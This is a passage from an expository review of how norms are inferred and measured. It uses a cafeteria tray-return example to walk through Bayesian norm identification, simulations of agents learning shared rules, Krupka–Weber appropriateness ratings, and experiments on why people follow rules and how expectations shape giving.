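4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These are the new probabilities, which become the priors for the next observation.

Suppose that at one o'clock the visitor sees a diner leave a tray, and then hears another diner object. The visitor was not sure beforehand that there was a norm, and considers only the three possibilities in the table. As in earlier examples, 65% of diners leave their trays if no norm applies, and 20% leave them if one does. When someone leaves a tray, the chance of an objection is 20% if a norm applies and 2% if none does, since somebody who likes a tidy room may object anyway.

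| | Before | After the diner leaves the tray | After the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 50% | 76% | 25% |
| "Return your tray" | 40% | 19% | 60% |
| "Return your tray if it is before two o'clock" | 10% | 5% | 15% |

The abandoned tray is evidence against a norm, but the objection is stronger evidence for one. "Return your tray" remains exactly four times as probable as the rule with a time limit, as it was in the prior, because both rules give the same likelihoods at one o'clock.

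If someone left a tray at three o'clock and another diner objected, "return your tray" would become about 12 times as probable as the rule with a time limit. If nobody objected, the two would be about equally probable. A rule that is missing from the list can never gain probability, however well it fits the behaviour. The list in this example doesn't include the rule that only people under 70 have to return their trays, so if that is the real rule, the visitor will never find out.

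In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) apply this method to agents that move between places on a map. They consider rules such as "never go to *n*", "eventually go to *n*" and "after visiting *c*, go to *n* next". They compare each rule separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms, and don't make the rules' probabilities add up to 1, because several rules may hold at once.

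Even so, some rules fit the behaviour equally well. In one of their examples, an agent can travel from *a* to *d* only through *b* or *c*, so a ban on going to *b* after *a* has the same effect as a duty to go to *c*. Similarly, "don't leave your tray on the table" and "take your tray to the station" are equivalent if those are the only two options. If the manager then puts out a trolley, the first rule allows people to leave their trays on it, but the second does not.

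### Shared norms and personal desires

The likelihoods above hold only if the visitor knows what diners would do without a norm. A newcomer has to learn both the norm and the diners' desires, which is much easier if, as Tan and Ong assume, norms are shared and desires are personal.

Suppose that half of all people like returning trays and always do so, while the other half return theirs if and only if a norm requires it. One diner returns a tray at ten lunches. This record is only twice as likely with a norm as without one, because one person's taste would explain all ten returns. Now suppose that ten different diners each return a tray once. Without a norm, all ten would need to have the taste, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. This record is therefore 1,024 times as likely with a norm as without one, even though it contains the same number of returned trays.

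In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) simulate agents that each have their own reward function but believe that the others may all be complying with a common set of rules. When an agent sees several others act against their apparent self-interest in the same way, it raises its probability that a rule requires this. The agents also assume that everyone else already knows the rules for certain. Oldenburg and Tan accept that this assumption can be false, but it means that each agent doesn't have to infer what the others believe about the rules.

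### How people infer norms

Tan and Ong tested whether laypeople reason in a similar way. They showed 200 participants in the United States two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, whom Bailey hasn't noticed, can either say nothing or ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

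For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm and the relevant desires were before anyone acted, and how likely each action would be with and without them. Tan and Ong used these answers to set the numbers in five Bayesian models. They then compared the models' outputs with what other participants inferred from the characters' actions. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would mean that the models' outputs and the participants' average judgements rose and fell together perfectly.

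| Model | What causes actions | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | norms and desires, and norms also affect desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | norms and desires, independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | desires, which norms affect | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desire-only | desires | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm-only | norms | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, participants thought the norm less likely after somebody broke it and more likely again after somebody objected. Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, partly because of participants' estimates. Participants thought a norm makes people more likely to want to comply, which the joint effect model rules out. They also thought a norm affects what people do even when their desires stay the same, which desire mediation rules out.

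The correlations support this choice for littering but not for trays, where both rejected models did better. Tan and Ong suggest that participants may have reasoned in different ways, which would make it hard to use average answers to tell the models apart. They also conclude that accurate predictions require both norms and desires, but in the tray story the desire-only model did exactly as well as the full one. Leaving out norms made predictions clearly worse only in the littering story.

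Many participants were also nearly certain from the start that the norm existed, so seeing someone comply could hardly make them more confident. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in an unfamiliar setting, where people would have no idea what the norms are.

The experiment tests how people infer norms, not whether they infer them correctly, because the stories did not establish whether a norm existed. A model that matched people's judgements perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

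To measure how accurately a newcomer works out a community's rule, researchers need a community whose rule they know and the newcomer doesn't. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) simulates such communities to test language models. The 50 possible norms are arbitrary, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue must take, so a newcomer can't rely on what it already knows about manners. The newcomer spends 200 steps running its own errands among agents who know the norm, and everyone can see when an agent is sanctioned. It then has to complete new errands without breaking the norm, even though the shortest route would break it.

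The best language model managed this in 55.3% of the tests. The models could sometimes correct themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from other agents' actions or the sanctions they received, which are the only evidence available to the visitor who just watches.

### Learning from reproaches

An observer can learn a rule by noting what people do just before others reproach them. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably people enforce the rule. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues assume that others notice 99% of breaches and sanction 99% of those they notice. They also allow a 1% chance at each step that somebody punishes an agent for a reason unrelated to norms, such as malice or a personal value. Under these assumptions, a reproach after an act that a candidate rule forbids multiplies the odds of that rule over no norm by 98, while silence divides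 them by 50.

People enforce few everyday norms this reliably. If they sanctioned only 20% of breaches, a reproach would still multiply the odds by 21, but silence would lower them by only a fifth.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) stresses that sanctions also inform everyone who sees or hears about them. They can do this without reaching their target. A diner who grumbles to a friend about trays people left behind yesterday punishes nobody, but the friend and a visitor who overhears at the next table both learn what people in the cafeteria are supposed to do.

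However, a sanction may not show which rule the person broke. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often show disapproval through silence, avoidance or exclusion. If everyone stops talking to a diner who left a tray, talked loudly and took the last dessert, the visitor can only guess why. Even a scolding about the tray fits several rules, such as "return your tray", "don't leave a mess" and "don't make work for the cleaner". To choose between them, the visitor would have to see what happens when someone leaves a clean tray, or spills coffee on the table after returning one.

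### Learning from compliance

Reproaches are rare where most people comply, so *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2013) proposes a method that learns from compliant behaviour. The observer works out an agent's goal, lists the other ways the agent could have reached it, and compares them with what the agent did. Steps that agents could have taken but always avoid may be forbidden, and steps they always take may be obligatory. For example, if travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change in London, although the connection is convenient, there may be a rule against changing there.

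The diners' goal might be to finish lunch and get back to work. Leaving the tray would get them back sooner, so a visitor who never sees anyone leave one may infer that it is prohibited. The method requires the observer to know what options people have and what each would be worth to them without the norm. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that the agents share a library of plans, which the observer also knows.

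They acknowledge that the method finds obligations that don't exist. Agents may always take a step because no other plan is available, or because it has a higher payoff. Real prohibitions can also lead the observer to infer false ones. If the only corridors to a room are forbidden, nobody enters the room, and the observer concludes that the room itself is forbidden.

In the basic version, a single breach permanently removes a true obligation from the list. Oren and Meneguzzi's extension counts how often behaviour fits each possible rule and how often it doesn't, and accepts the rule if the ratio is above a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the visitor would accept "return your tray" at a return rate of 80% (a ratio of 4), but not at 70%. The right threshold can't be determined from the record, since a weak norm might lead to a return rate of 70%, while a common preference might lead to 80%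 without any norm.

Cranefield and colleagues use both kinds of evidence, updating the odds of each rule once for the sanctions and once for the route an agent chose. They compared their method with one that learns only from sanctions and with Oren and Meneguzzi's. They judged each method by the plans its inferred rules would allow, because different rules can require the same behaviour. Precision is the percentage of those plans that comply with the true rules, and recall is the percentage of all compliant plans that the inferred rules allow. The table shows average results after 20 observations.

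| Chance of a violation | Both kinds of evidence (precision / recall) | Sanctions only | Compliance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The other two methods did badly because they inferred so many restrictions that they rejected nearly every permissible plan. But the comparison probably favours the combined method. Cranefield and colleagues generated the behaviour with the same model of decision-making that their method assumes, and they acknowledge that the three methods can express different kinds of norms. Even with these advantages, after 20 observations with a 1% chance of violation, more than a third of the plans that the combined method allowed broke a norm.

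### When people share more than a norm

The visitor could easily infer a norm from ten diners who all returned their trays because the diners' tastes were independent. Now suppose the visitor allows a 10% chance that either everyone in this country likes returning trays or nobody does. The probability that all ten return their trays without a norm is then at least 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The evidence for a norm drops from 1,024:1 to about 20:1, and it can't rise above 20:1 even if the visitor watches a thousand diners return their trays.

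Shared circumstances can make people seem to follow a norm, just as they can make members of a group seem to influence one another. If the only way out of a cafeteria passes the tray station, everyone may return their trays because it is convenient.

In Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, a learner made several mistakes of this kind. It watched three experienced agents who gathered apples near a river and followed five rules, including ones about cleaning the river and paying the cleaner. The learner considered 68 possible rules and saw no sanctions. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the rules the others practised, but these made up only 32% of all the rules it had accepted. When the others practised just one rule, this share fell to 6%.

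Some of the learner's errors were what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For instance, it inferred that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. No agent had done so, but only because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. The learner also accepted overlapping rules that differed only in a number, because it evaluated each rule separately and did not lower its confidence in one when another explained the behaviour.

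Shared circumstances can also hide a norm. The farmer in the simulation had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples but had to run after the cleaner to do it, and often failed. The learner gave this rule an average probability of only 0.4, because it tended to treat difficulty in complying as the absence of a duty. A visitor might make the same mistake when the queue for the tray station is very long.

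People can also share habits that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues set up groups of language models that discussed exam questions and shared their reasoning with a newcomer only if its messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. In one experiment, the group also had habits that didn't affect whether it accepted the newcomer, such as using the invented word "velmish". The newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the habits most. One newcomer described the norm as requiring the symbol and all the habits. Methods that took sanctions into account reduced this copying but didn't stop it.

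Sanctions can't help identify a norm that nobody breaks. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, silence after permitted behaviour is equally likely with and without the norm, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The visitor has to rely on compliance, which is informative only if people would otherwise behave differently. If 35% of diners would return their trays without a norm, 500 returned trays in a row are overwhelming evidence that *something* else is influencing them. But if only one diner in a thousand would stand on a table without a rule against it, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 diners would do so. Seeing none of them do it therefore multiplies the odds of there being a rule by only about 1.6. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by putting at least one violator in every community that a newcomer learns from.

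Acting on the assumption that norms are shared can also make it true. In another of Oldenburg and Tan's simulations, three agents began without any established norms. Each assumed that the others might be following common rules and tried out the rules that seemed likely. The others took these trials for compliance, and the group came to agree on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose. Similarly, newcomers to a cafeteria might mistake a few tidy people's habit for a norm and begin to return their own trays. Later visitors would see more people returning trays and might rightly conclude that people there now expect it.

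## Measuring norms by asking people to rate actions

So far the visitor has tried to infer the tray norm from the behaviour that the norm should explain. Krupka and Weber instead measure norms separately, by asking one group of people how appropriate each action is, and then check whether those ratings predict what a different group does.

In the cafeteria, the visitor would describe a diner who has finished lunch and list what the diner could do, such as leave the tray, put it on a trolley or take it to the station. Raters would rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The visitor would then pick one action at random and pay a bonus to everyone who gave it the most common rating.

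The bonus turns the survey into a coordination game. A rater who sees nothing wrong with leaving trays still does best to answer "very inappropriate" if most of the others will. In principle the raters could coordinate on anything, such as the leftmost box, but Krupka and Weber assume that a shared view of what is appropriate is the most obvious choice. They left out a neutral rating because raters could have agreed on it without thinking about the norm.

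### Giving and taking

Krupka and Weber applied the method to two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator can give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same 11 final divisions, so a dictator who cared only about how much each player ends up with would choose the same division in both.

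199 people who did not play the game rated the actions in one version of it, for a possible bonus of $5 or $10. Krupka and Weber scored the four ratings as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Dictator / recipient | Standard version | Rating | Bully version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | give nothing | −0.80 | take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 / $2 | give $2 | −0.44 | take $3 | −0.67 |
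| $6 / $4 | give $4 | 0.14 | take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | give $5 | 0.87 | do nothing | 0.93 |
| $0 / $10 | give $10 | 0.18 | give $5 | 0.04 |

Raters favoured the equal division in both versions but judged keeping $6 to $9 more harshly when it meant taking money. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more dictators would divide equally in the bully version. They also predicted that more of the remaining dictators would keep everything, because being slightly selfish had lost much of its advantage.

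Both predictions held for 106 other students who played for real money. Nine gave away more than half. Of the rest, 17% divided equally in the standard version and 37% in the bully version. Among those who kept more than half, 40% kept everything in the standard version and 52% in the bully version.

### The price of acting appropriately

To estimate how much dictators care about the norm, Krupka and Weber simplify their formula by assuming that every dollar is worth the same amount, β:

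u(*a*) = βπ(*a*) + γN(*a*)

They put the average ratings in place of N and fit a logit model to the choices, which gives β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. In the standard version, a dictator who divides equally instead of keeping everything gives up $5, which lowers utility by 5 × 0.656 = 3.28. Dividing equally is rated 1.67 higher than keeping everything, which raises utility by 1.67 × 1.858 = 3.10, so the log-odds of dividing equally are −0.18. In the bully version the difference in ratings is 1.83 and the log-odds are 0.12. For every 100 dictators who keep everything, the model predicts that 84 divide equally in the standard version and 113 in the bully version. The actual figures were 50 and 113.

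Moving from the bottom of the rating scale to the top raises N by 2, so a person would give up 2γ/β dollars for it, or $5.66 here. Krupka and Weber repeated the calculation for two published experiments by other researchers:

- Dictators could leave the game with $10, and the recipient would never learn about it. Average giving fell by about half. Raters gave this quiet exit −0.07, but gave −0.82 to staying in the game and keeping the $10. The estimated price was $5.68.
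- Dictators with $5 could also take $1 from the recipient. Fewer of them then divided equally. The extra option raised the rating of keeping the whole $5 from −0.75 to −0.26, so N depended on the menu. The estimated price was $2.67.

Pooling the three experiments gives an estimate of $4.95, but this is not a general price of obeying norms. The lowest estimate comes from the game with the smallest stakes, and the weights from the $10 games predict too much equal sharing in the $5 games. "Very inappropriate" may mean something different when there is less money to keep.

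### What a measured norm identifies

Knowing N does not by itself reveal γ. Suppose that raters in the cafeteria give returning a tray 0.8 and leaving it −0.2, a difference of 1. If 80% of diners return their trays, then

taste + γ × 1 = 1.39

As before, the taste could be −0.61 with γ = 2, or it could be 1.39 with γ = 0 if diners know the rule but don't care about it.

Suppose that in a second cafeteria the ratings differ by only 0.5 and 60% of diners return their trays, so the log-odds are about 0.39. If tastes are the same in both rooms, a fall of 0.5 in the difference between ratings has lowered the log-odds by 1, so γ must be 2. This calculation relies on an exclusion restriction: whatever changes the ratings must not change tastes. Suppose instead that diners in the second room also care less about tidiness, so that the taste is 0.39 in the first room and −0.11 in the second. Then the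 same data imply that γ is only 1. In general, if the taste rises by λ for each rise of 1 in the difference between ratings, the calculation gives γ + λ. If λ were 2 in this example, γ would be 0. The norm would then have no effect, and the ratings would predict behaviour only because they reflect what people like.

The bully version meets part of this requirement, because it changes the ratings and keeps the possible payoffs fixed. But some dictators may dislike taking money from people, whatever anyone else thinks of it. This dislike could reduce the number of dictators who take and, if raters know it is common, also lower the ratings of taking.

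*Measuring Social Norms in Economics* (Görges and Nosenzo, 2020) discusses a common survey question, whether a pre-school child suffers when the mother works. Researchers who treat agreement as a sign of a norm against mothers having jobs could be wrong, because people may agree for another reason, such as bad local nurseries, which would keep mothers at home even without a norm. Görges and Nosenzo conclude that researchers must measure a norm to show its effect on behaviour, but that something from outside must also change the norm.

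*Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences* (Carpenter and Robbett, 2022) shows how much estimates of social preferences can change when norms are added to the model. Of the 598 participants, 399 made 45 choices between two divisions of money, and the others rated the options for social appropriateness. In a model without norms, a typical person would give up 52 cents to raise the payoff of a worse-off partner by $1. Adding the ratings lowered this to 32 cents, so some of the apparent concern for the partner was concern for the norm.

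The bias can also run the other way. When Carpenter and Robbett included outcomes in their model, moving from the bottom of the rating scale to the top was worth only 80 cents to $1. This isn't directly comparable with Krupka and Weber's $5, because the two studies used different choices. But Krupka and Weber's model has no term for wanting to help the recipient. In both versions of their game, up to the equal division, better-rated divisions also leave the recipient with more money. Their γ may therefore include some altruism.

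Carpenter and Robbett also considered whether everyone might be following a norm but disagreeing about what it is. They simulated people who always chose the option they had rated most appropriate, and the estimates were very different from those for the real participants. They estimated that slightly more than half of the participants were strong altruists who cared little about the norm. Most of the others looked like moderate altruists when the model left out the ratings, but like norm followers when it included them.

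### Asking for personal views first

A Krupka–Weber rating measures what people believe the group's view to be, which may differ from what its members think. In the earlier example of pluralistic ignorance, raters would give the same answers in both cafeterias, even though 80% of diners in one and 10% in the other actually disapproved of leaving trays.

Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced a method in 2009 that would distinguish the two rooms. They first asked participants whether a dictator *should* divide the money about equally, then paid them for correctly guessing how many others had said yes. Görges and Nosenzo describe a study of young husbands in Saudi Arabia, where nearly 90% thought it appropriate for women to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed. Asking only for personal views would have suggested a norm in favour of women working, even though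 few women in the country had jobs.

The two-step method also makes it clearer which belief the researcher has measured. A Krupka–Weber rater has to guess what others will guess about what others think, and so on without end. In the two-step method, people guess answers that others have already given.

The weakness of this method is that researchers can't check whether people report their own opinions truthfully, so they can't pay them for doing so. Görges and Nosenzo imagine respondents who disapprove of contraception before marriage, and know that most others do too, but tell the researcher that they approve. If they expect others to give the same polite answer, they will guess that most people approve. If they are right, they earn the bonus, and the researcher records a norm that doesn't exist. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure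 norms, cites a test by Diego Aycinena and colleagues that found only a small and statistically insignificant effect of this kind.

They also warn of false positives when the question allows only one answer. Suppose nobody in the cafeteria minds whether trays go on the upper or lower rack. If the visitor asks which rack people should use, most diners may still name the upper one and guess that others will too.

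### Replication and rewording

In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated the rating experiment online in 2024 with 751 people, chosen to represent the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Only three of the 22 average ratings under the paid Krupka–Weber method differed significantly from the originals. Some participants instead gave their own judgement of what is socially appropriate, and others guessed the most common of those judgements. Every method showed that people consider taking worse than giving, and paying for correct answers made no significant difference.

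The Krupka–Weber method found a smaller gap than asking people for their own judgement. For divisions that left the dictator with more than half, the average rating was 0.22 lower in the bully version under the Krupka–Weber method, but 0.43 lower when people gave their own judgement. Huffman and colleagues suggest that raters who are unsure how others will answer may rely on the payoffs instead, which are the same in both versions. Confusion may also contribute, as almost half the raters misunderstood the Krupka–Weber task at first.

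People's own judgements also gave the best predictions of what Krupka and Weber's dictators had done, but only by a small margin. They scored 417.8 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, and the new paid Krupka–Weber ratings scored 419.6. In another comparison that Charness and colleagues review, Krupka–Weber ratings predicted behaviour better than the two-step method did.

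The original instructions contain a conflict, because they ask raters what they believe but promise to pay them for matching others. In *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, König-Kersting (2024) tested whether this conflict affects ratings, using 1,228 people online. Some saw constant reminders of the payment and some saw none. Others read reworded instructions without the conflict, or answered unpaid questions about their own view or most people's. Ratings did not differ significantly between the versions.

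In the first of König-Kersting's two experiments, only 52% of participants could say afterwards which task they had done. Average ratings ran from −0.10 to 0.56, a much narrower range than in the original study. Careless answers would narrow the range and also hide differences between the instructions. But participants who remembered the task gave similar ratings to those who didn't, and adding comprehension questions in the second experiment did not change the ratings.

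Both studies used dictator games, where personal views and the group's norm largely coincide. Their results therefore don't show that an unpaid question about personal views would work in the cafeteria with pluralistic ignorance.

### Agreement without a norm

Raters may coordinate on something other than a norm. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020) tried to induce this by attaching smiling and frowning faces to the ratings and making one face larger than the rest. Raters chose the conspicuous answer more often when people lacked clear expectations about appropriate behaviour, but the faces made little difference when expectations were clear. Charness and colleagues note that the distortion did not recur in a second study.

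A law, like a large smiley, could give raters a way to coordinate without drawing on norms. For example, raters asked about driving slightly above or below the speed limit could match one another by approving of every legal speed and condemning every illegal one. Tom Lane and colleagues found little sign of this. Evidence also suggests that raters do draw on norms. In a study of tipping and punctuality that Krupka and Weber describe, foreign students in the United States gave different ratings when they had to match Americans than when they had to match people from their own country, in line with known differences between those countries.

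The risk is greatest where it isn't clear whether a norm exists, which is where the visitor most needs help. An average rating can also hide disagreement. Giving the recipient all $10 had an average rating of 0.18, which looks like mild approval, but 43% of raters called it very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate. Görges and Nosenzo describe a study in rural Kenya where, on average, people thought it appropriate to share most of one's wealth with other villagers. A closer analysis found one group that supported sharing and another that thought people should accumulate wealth. If a cafeteria contained two such groups, no single N would describe the rule its diners follow.

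### Ratings that follow behaviour

Another worry is that raters approve of whatever people usually do. The ratings would then predict behaviour because they describe it, and the norm would explain nothing. Krupka and Weber reply that their raters overwhelmingly favoured equal division, which only a minority of dictators chose. The ratings predict the dictators' choices only when combined with a desire for money.

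People may also rate actions so as to excuse their own. Krupka and Weber avoided this by using different people as raters and dictators. Charness and colleagues report that Hande Erkut and colleagues tested this directly and found that dictators, recipients and people who had only read about the game gave similar ratings. But another study found that earlier experience of the dictator game affected ratings of it, though not ratings of everyday situations. Payment usually changes little, but it may help here, since a study with larger samples found that it reduced bias when raters had a selfish reason to answer inaccurately.

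### Norms against principles of justice

Hargreaves Heap, Matakos and Weber (2020), in *Non-selfish behaviour*, compared norms with social preferences by measuring both for each person, in two survey experiments with 2,408 participants. Participants learned how incomes in a group had come about and picked which of four principles of justice they thought should apply. They also chose an actual distribution of income, from a set in which each option matched one of the principles, and rated the distributions by the Krupka–Weber method.

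The longer version of the paper, *Non-selfish behavior* (2022), reports that about 38% of participants picked a form of meritocracy as their principle, and only 14% picked maximin, which makes the worst-off member as well off as possible. But 49% thought maximin was the social norm, and 50% chose the maximin distribution. The norm people perceived also explained their individual choices better than their own principle did. Those who were confident in their principle were more likely to act on it.

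Participants might have rated a distribution highly because they had just chosen it, so Hargreaves Heap and colleagues put the ratings before the choice in the second experiment. The norm still did better. But rating the distributions first may remind people of the norm just before they choose.

A person's principle of justice is also a doubtful measure of their preferences. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues argue that anyone with a social preference over distributions must rely on some such principle. But a person may endorse meritocracy and still feel sorry for the poorest member of the group. A question about which principle *should* apply elicits what Bicchieri calls a personal normative belief, not a taste. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people often follow what they take to be the group's standard instead of their own, but weaker evidence that they follow a norm instead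 of doing what they like.

### Ratings as behavioural data

A paid rating is a choice with consequences, so in one sense it is as much behavioural data as a returned tray. But raters would earn just as much by all choosing the leftmost box, so only the words "socially appropriate" connect their ratings to a norm. The visitor has to assume that raters understand these words as intended and use them to coordinate, much as the visitor has to trust diners' answers about how likely a scolding is. Unpaid raters usually give the same answers, which also suggests that ratings are closer to testimony than to ordinary choices.

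Ratings add information that tray counts do not contain, and with a suitable exclusion restriction the two together can identify γ. But they cannot show that any particular diner is willing to follow the rule. Görges and Nosenzo point out that measuring that willingness requires something separate, such as a task that tests how readily people obey an arbitrary rule.

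## Experiments that change expectations, observers and groups

In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) measure people's willingness to follow rules using a task in which the rule helps nobody. Participants walk a stick figure across a screen with five red traffic lights. The instructions state that the rule is to wait at each light until it turns green. Participants lose money for every second they wait, and there is no penalty for walking through a red light. A diner may return a tray to enjoy a tidy room, avoid a scolding or spare the cleaner work, but these participants have no such reason to wait.

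Kimbrough and Vostroknutov treat waiting as a sign of φ, the weight a person puts on norms in general. For a dictator who divides 2 units of money and keeps *x* of them, they write utility as

*x* − φ*g*(|*x* − 1|)

where the norm is to keep 1 and *g* is the cost of departing from it, which rises ever faster with the distance. If *g* is the square of the distance, a dictator with a φ of 5 keeps 1.1 units, one with a φ of 1 keeps 1.5, and one with a φ of 0.5 or less keeps everything. If people differ in both φ and *g*, their choices in the game cannot separate the two, just as tray counts could not split γ from N. The traffic lights provide a measure of φ from outside the game, as long as the same weight applies in both settings.

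Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tested this with a public goods game, in which members of a group pay into a common fund that benefits them all. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by contributing less. Without telling participants, the researchers grouped those who had waited longest at the lights together, and those who had waited least together. The groups of rule-followers kept up their contributions over repeated rounds, while contributions in the other groups quickly fell. In unsorted groups, how long a person had waited did not predict how much they contributed.

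The unsorted groups count against two other explanations. If people waited at the lights because they were generous by nature, they should have contributed more in any group. If they waited because they hadn't realised that it cost them money, they should also have contributed more in any group, since they would probably overlook the cost of contributing too. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest instead that there is a norm of contributing as long as others do. In a mixed group, the rule-breakers contribute little, and the rule-followers then no longer feel obliged to contribute.

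Patient people might behave the same way for selfish reasons, contributing now so that others will contribute later. But rule-followers also gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot do anything in return.

### Why people obey a pointless rule

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) reduced the task to a single light and ran experiments with 14,034 people, mostly American workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants started with $1 and lost five cents a second, and the light turned green after 12 seconds. In the basic version, 70% waited. When participants first had to answer questions about how their choice would affect their earnings, 58% waited, so some of those who waited in the basic version probably hadn't thought about the cost.

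Habits from real roads don't explain the rest. In an abstract version, with a grey waiting area and a cross instead of the light, 60% waited. Other researchers found rates of 53% among young people in a Berlin laboratory and 55% in a Swedish panel. The result doesn't depend on patience either. In another task, the rule was to put balls into a blue bucket even though a yellow one paid more, and participants from five countries followed it 56% of the time on average.

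Gächter and colleagues then changed one possible motive at a time. Some participants decided in advance whether they would wait if different shares of other people disapproved of breaking the rule, or if different shares followed it. In separate experiments, breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and in some of these experiments participants who broke it could also lose all their earnings from the task.

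| Change | Followed the rule before | Followed the rule after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of others who disapprove of breaking the rule rises from at most 20% to over 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of others who follow the rule rises from at most 20% to over 80% | 36% | 60% |
| Breaking the rule cancels a donation | 55% | 61% |
| Breaking it also brings a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 61% | 62% |
| That chance rises to 90% | 62% | 78% |

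These figures show that people will follow a costly rule without fear of punishment or concern for others, and that expectations affect whether they do. They are less useful for ranking the motives, because the size of each effect depends on how large a change the researchers made. A $1 donation raised the rate by about seven percentage points, but a larger donation might have raised it more.

About 22% of participants said they would follow the rule however few people disapproved of breaking it, and 23% said they would follow it however few others followed it. Gächter and colleagues take these figures as a lower bound on the share of people who respect rules for their own sake. Random answers are unlikely to explain them. In the first experiment on disapproval, 22% of participants gave inconsistent answers, such as following the rule when few people disapproved but not when more did. Even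 if all of them had clicked at random, this would have made fewer than one in 100 of all participants look like an unconditional rule-follower. It is harder to rule out that some people gave the same answer five times without reading the questions.

The figures may still not be a true lower bound, because each participant received only one kind of information. Someone who would wait regardless of what others approve of may do so because they expect most others to wait, and might stop if they learned otherwise. The share of people who would wait regardless of what others do or approve of could therefore be below 22%.

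About 30% of participants had the conditional preference that Bicchieri requires for a social norm. They broke the rule when few others supported it and followed it once enough did.

### Obeying the experimenter

Participants in an experiment may do what they think the researcher wants, a problem known as experimenter demand. It seems especially serious here, because the researcher states the rule and participants have no other reason to follow it. Gächter and colleagues reply that demand is what they are studying, since every rule demands something. They also repeated the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham, where the researchers knew who the participants were. There, 60% of 103 students followed the rule, compared with 58% of the anonymous participants online. If people waited mainly to make a good impression on the researcher, one would expect a larger difference,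 although students and online workers may differ in other ways.

The reply works well for laws, orders and signs on the wall, but less well for the tray norm, which nobody in the cafeteria has announced. A diner who obeys authorities might return the tray if a manager asked, but still ignore what the other diners expect. The public goods game is better evidence because nobody told the participants to contribute. If rule-followers had contributed to please the researcher, they would have done so in unsorted groups too.

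### What others do and what they approve of

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing*, used the dictator game to compare empirical and normative expectations. Raihani and McAuliffe (2014) describe the design in *Dictator Game Giving*. Some dictators learned that most others had been fair (giving at least 40% of the money) or selfish (giving 20% or less). Some learned instead what other dictators thought one should give. Others received both kinds of information, which conflicted for some of them.

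More players in the dictator role of a dictator game shared fairly when they learned that fairness was common, or that others approved of it, than when they learned the same about selfishness. The researchers chose who received which message, so differences in taste between the groups probably don't explain the result. A fixed liking for equal outcomes cannot explain it either, because the possible outcomes were the same for everyone.

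When the messages conflicted, dictators shared fairly about as often whether they were told that others approved of fairness but acted selfishly, or the reverse. This suggests that the two kinds of expectation matter equally. But Bicchieri and Xiao base their conclusion, that people do the right thing only if others do, on what the dictators themselves expected. Beliefs about what others *do* predicted a dictator's choice, and beliefs about what others *approve of* added nothing significant to the prediction.

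That second finding is weaker evidence about causes, because the researchers did not assign these beliefs directly. A dictator who wants to keep the money has a reason to believe that others keep it too, so wanting the money may produce the belief. Kölle and Quercia, in *The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation*, found a similar pattern, also by comparing stated beliefs with behaviour, in public goods experiments with 243 participants. When people didn't know what others would contribute, they thought it most appropriate to contribute everything but expected others to contribute only half. In that case, what they thought appropriate did not predict average contributions.

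Raihani and McAuliffe got the opposite result with about 1,200 dictators on Mechanical Turk, who each had $1 to divide. Some read that most dictators give at least 50 cents, and others read "It is suggested" that they give this much. A control group read that most people on the website are under 50 years old, and 38% of them gave at least 50 cents. The suggestion raised this rate to about 61% (an increase of 0.96 in log-odds). The statement about other dictators raised it to about 46% (an increase of 0.35), which could be due to chance. The results for messages about giving 20 cents were similar but weaker.

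Giving rates in the experiment differed even between two control groups that should have behaved alike. In the second control group, which read that most people on the website are at least 20 years old, 48% gave 50 cents or more. This differed by almost 11 points from the rate in the first, although neither group's message about age should affect generosity. The suggestion has a clear effect compared with either group, but the statement about what others do has no visible effect compared with the second.

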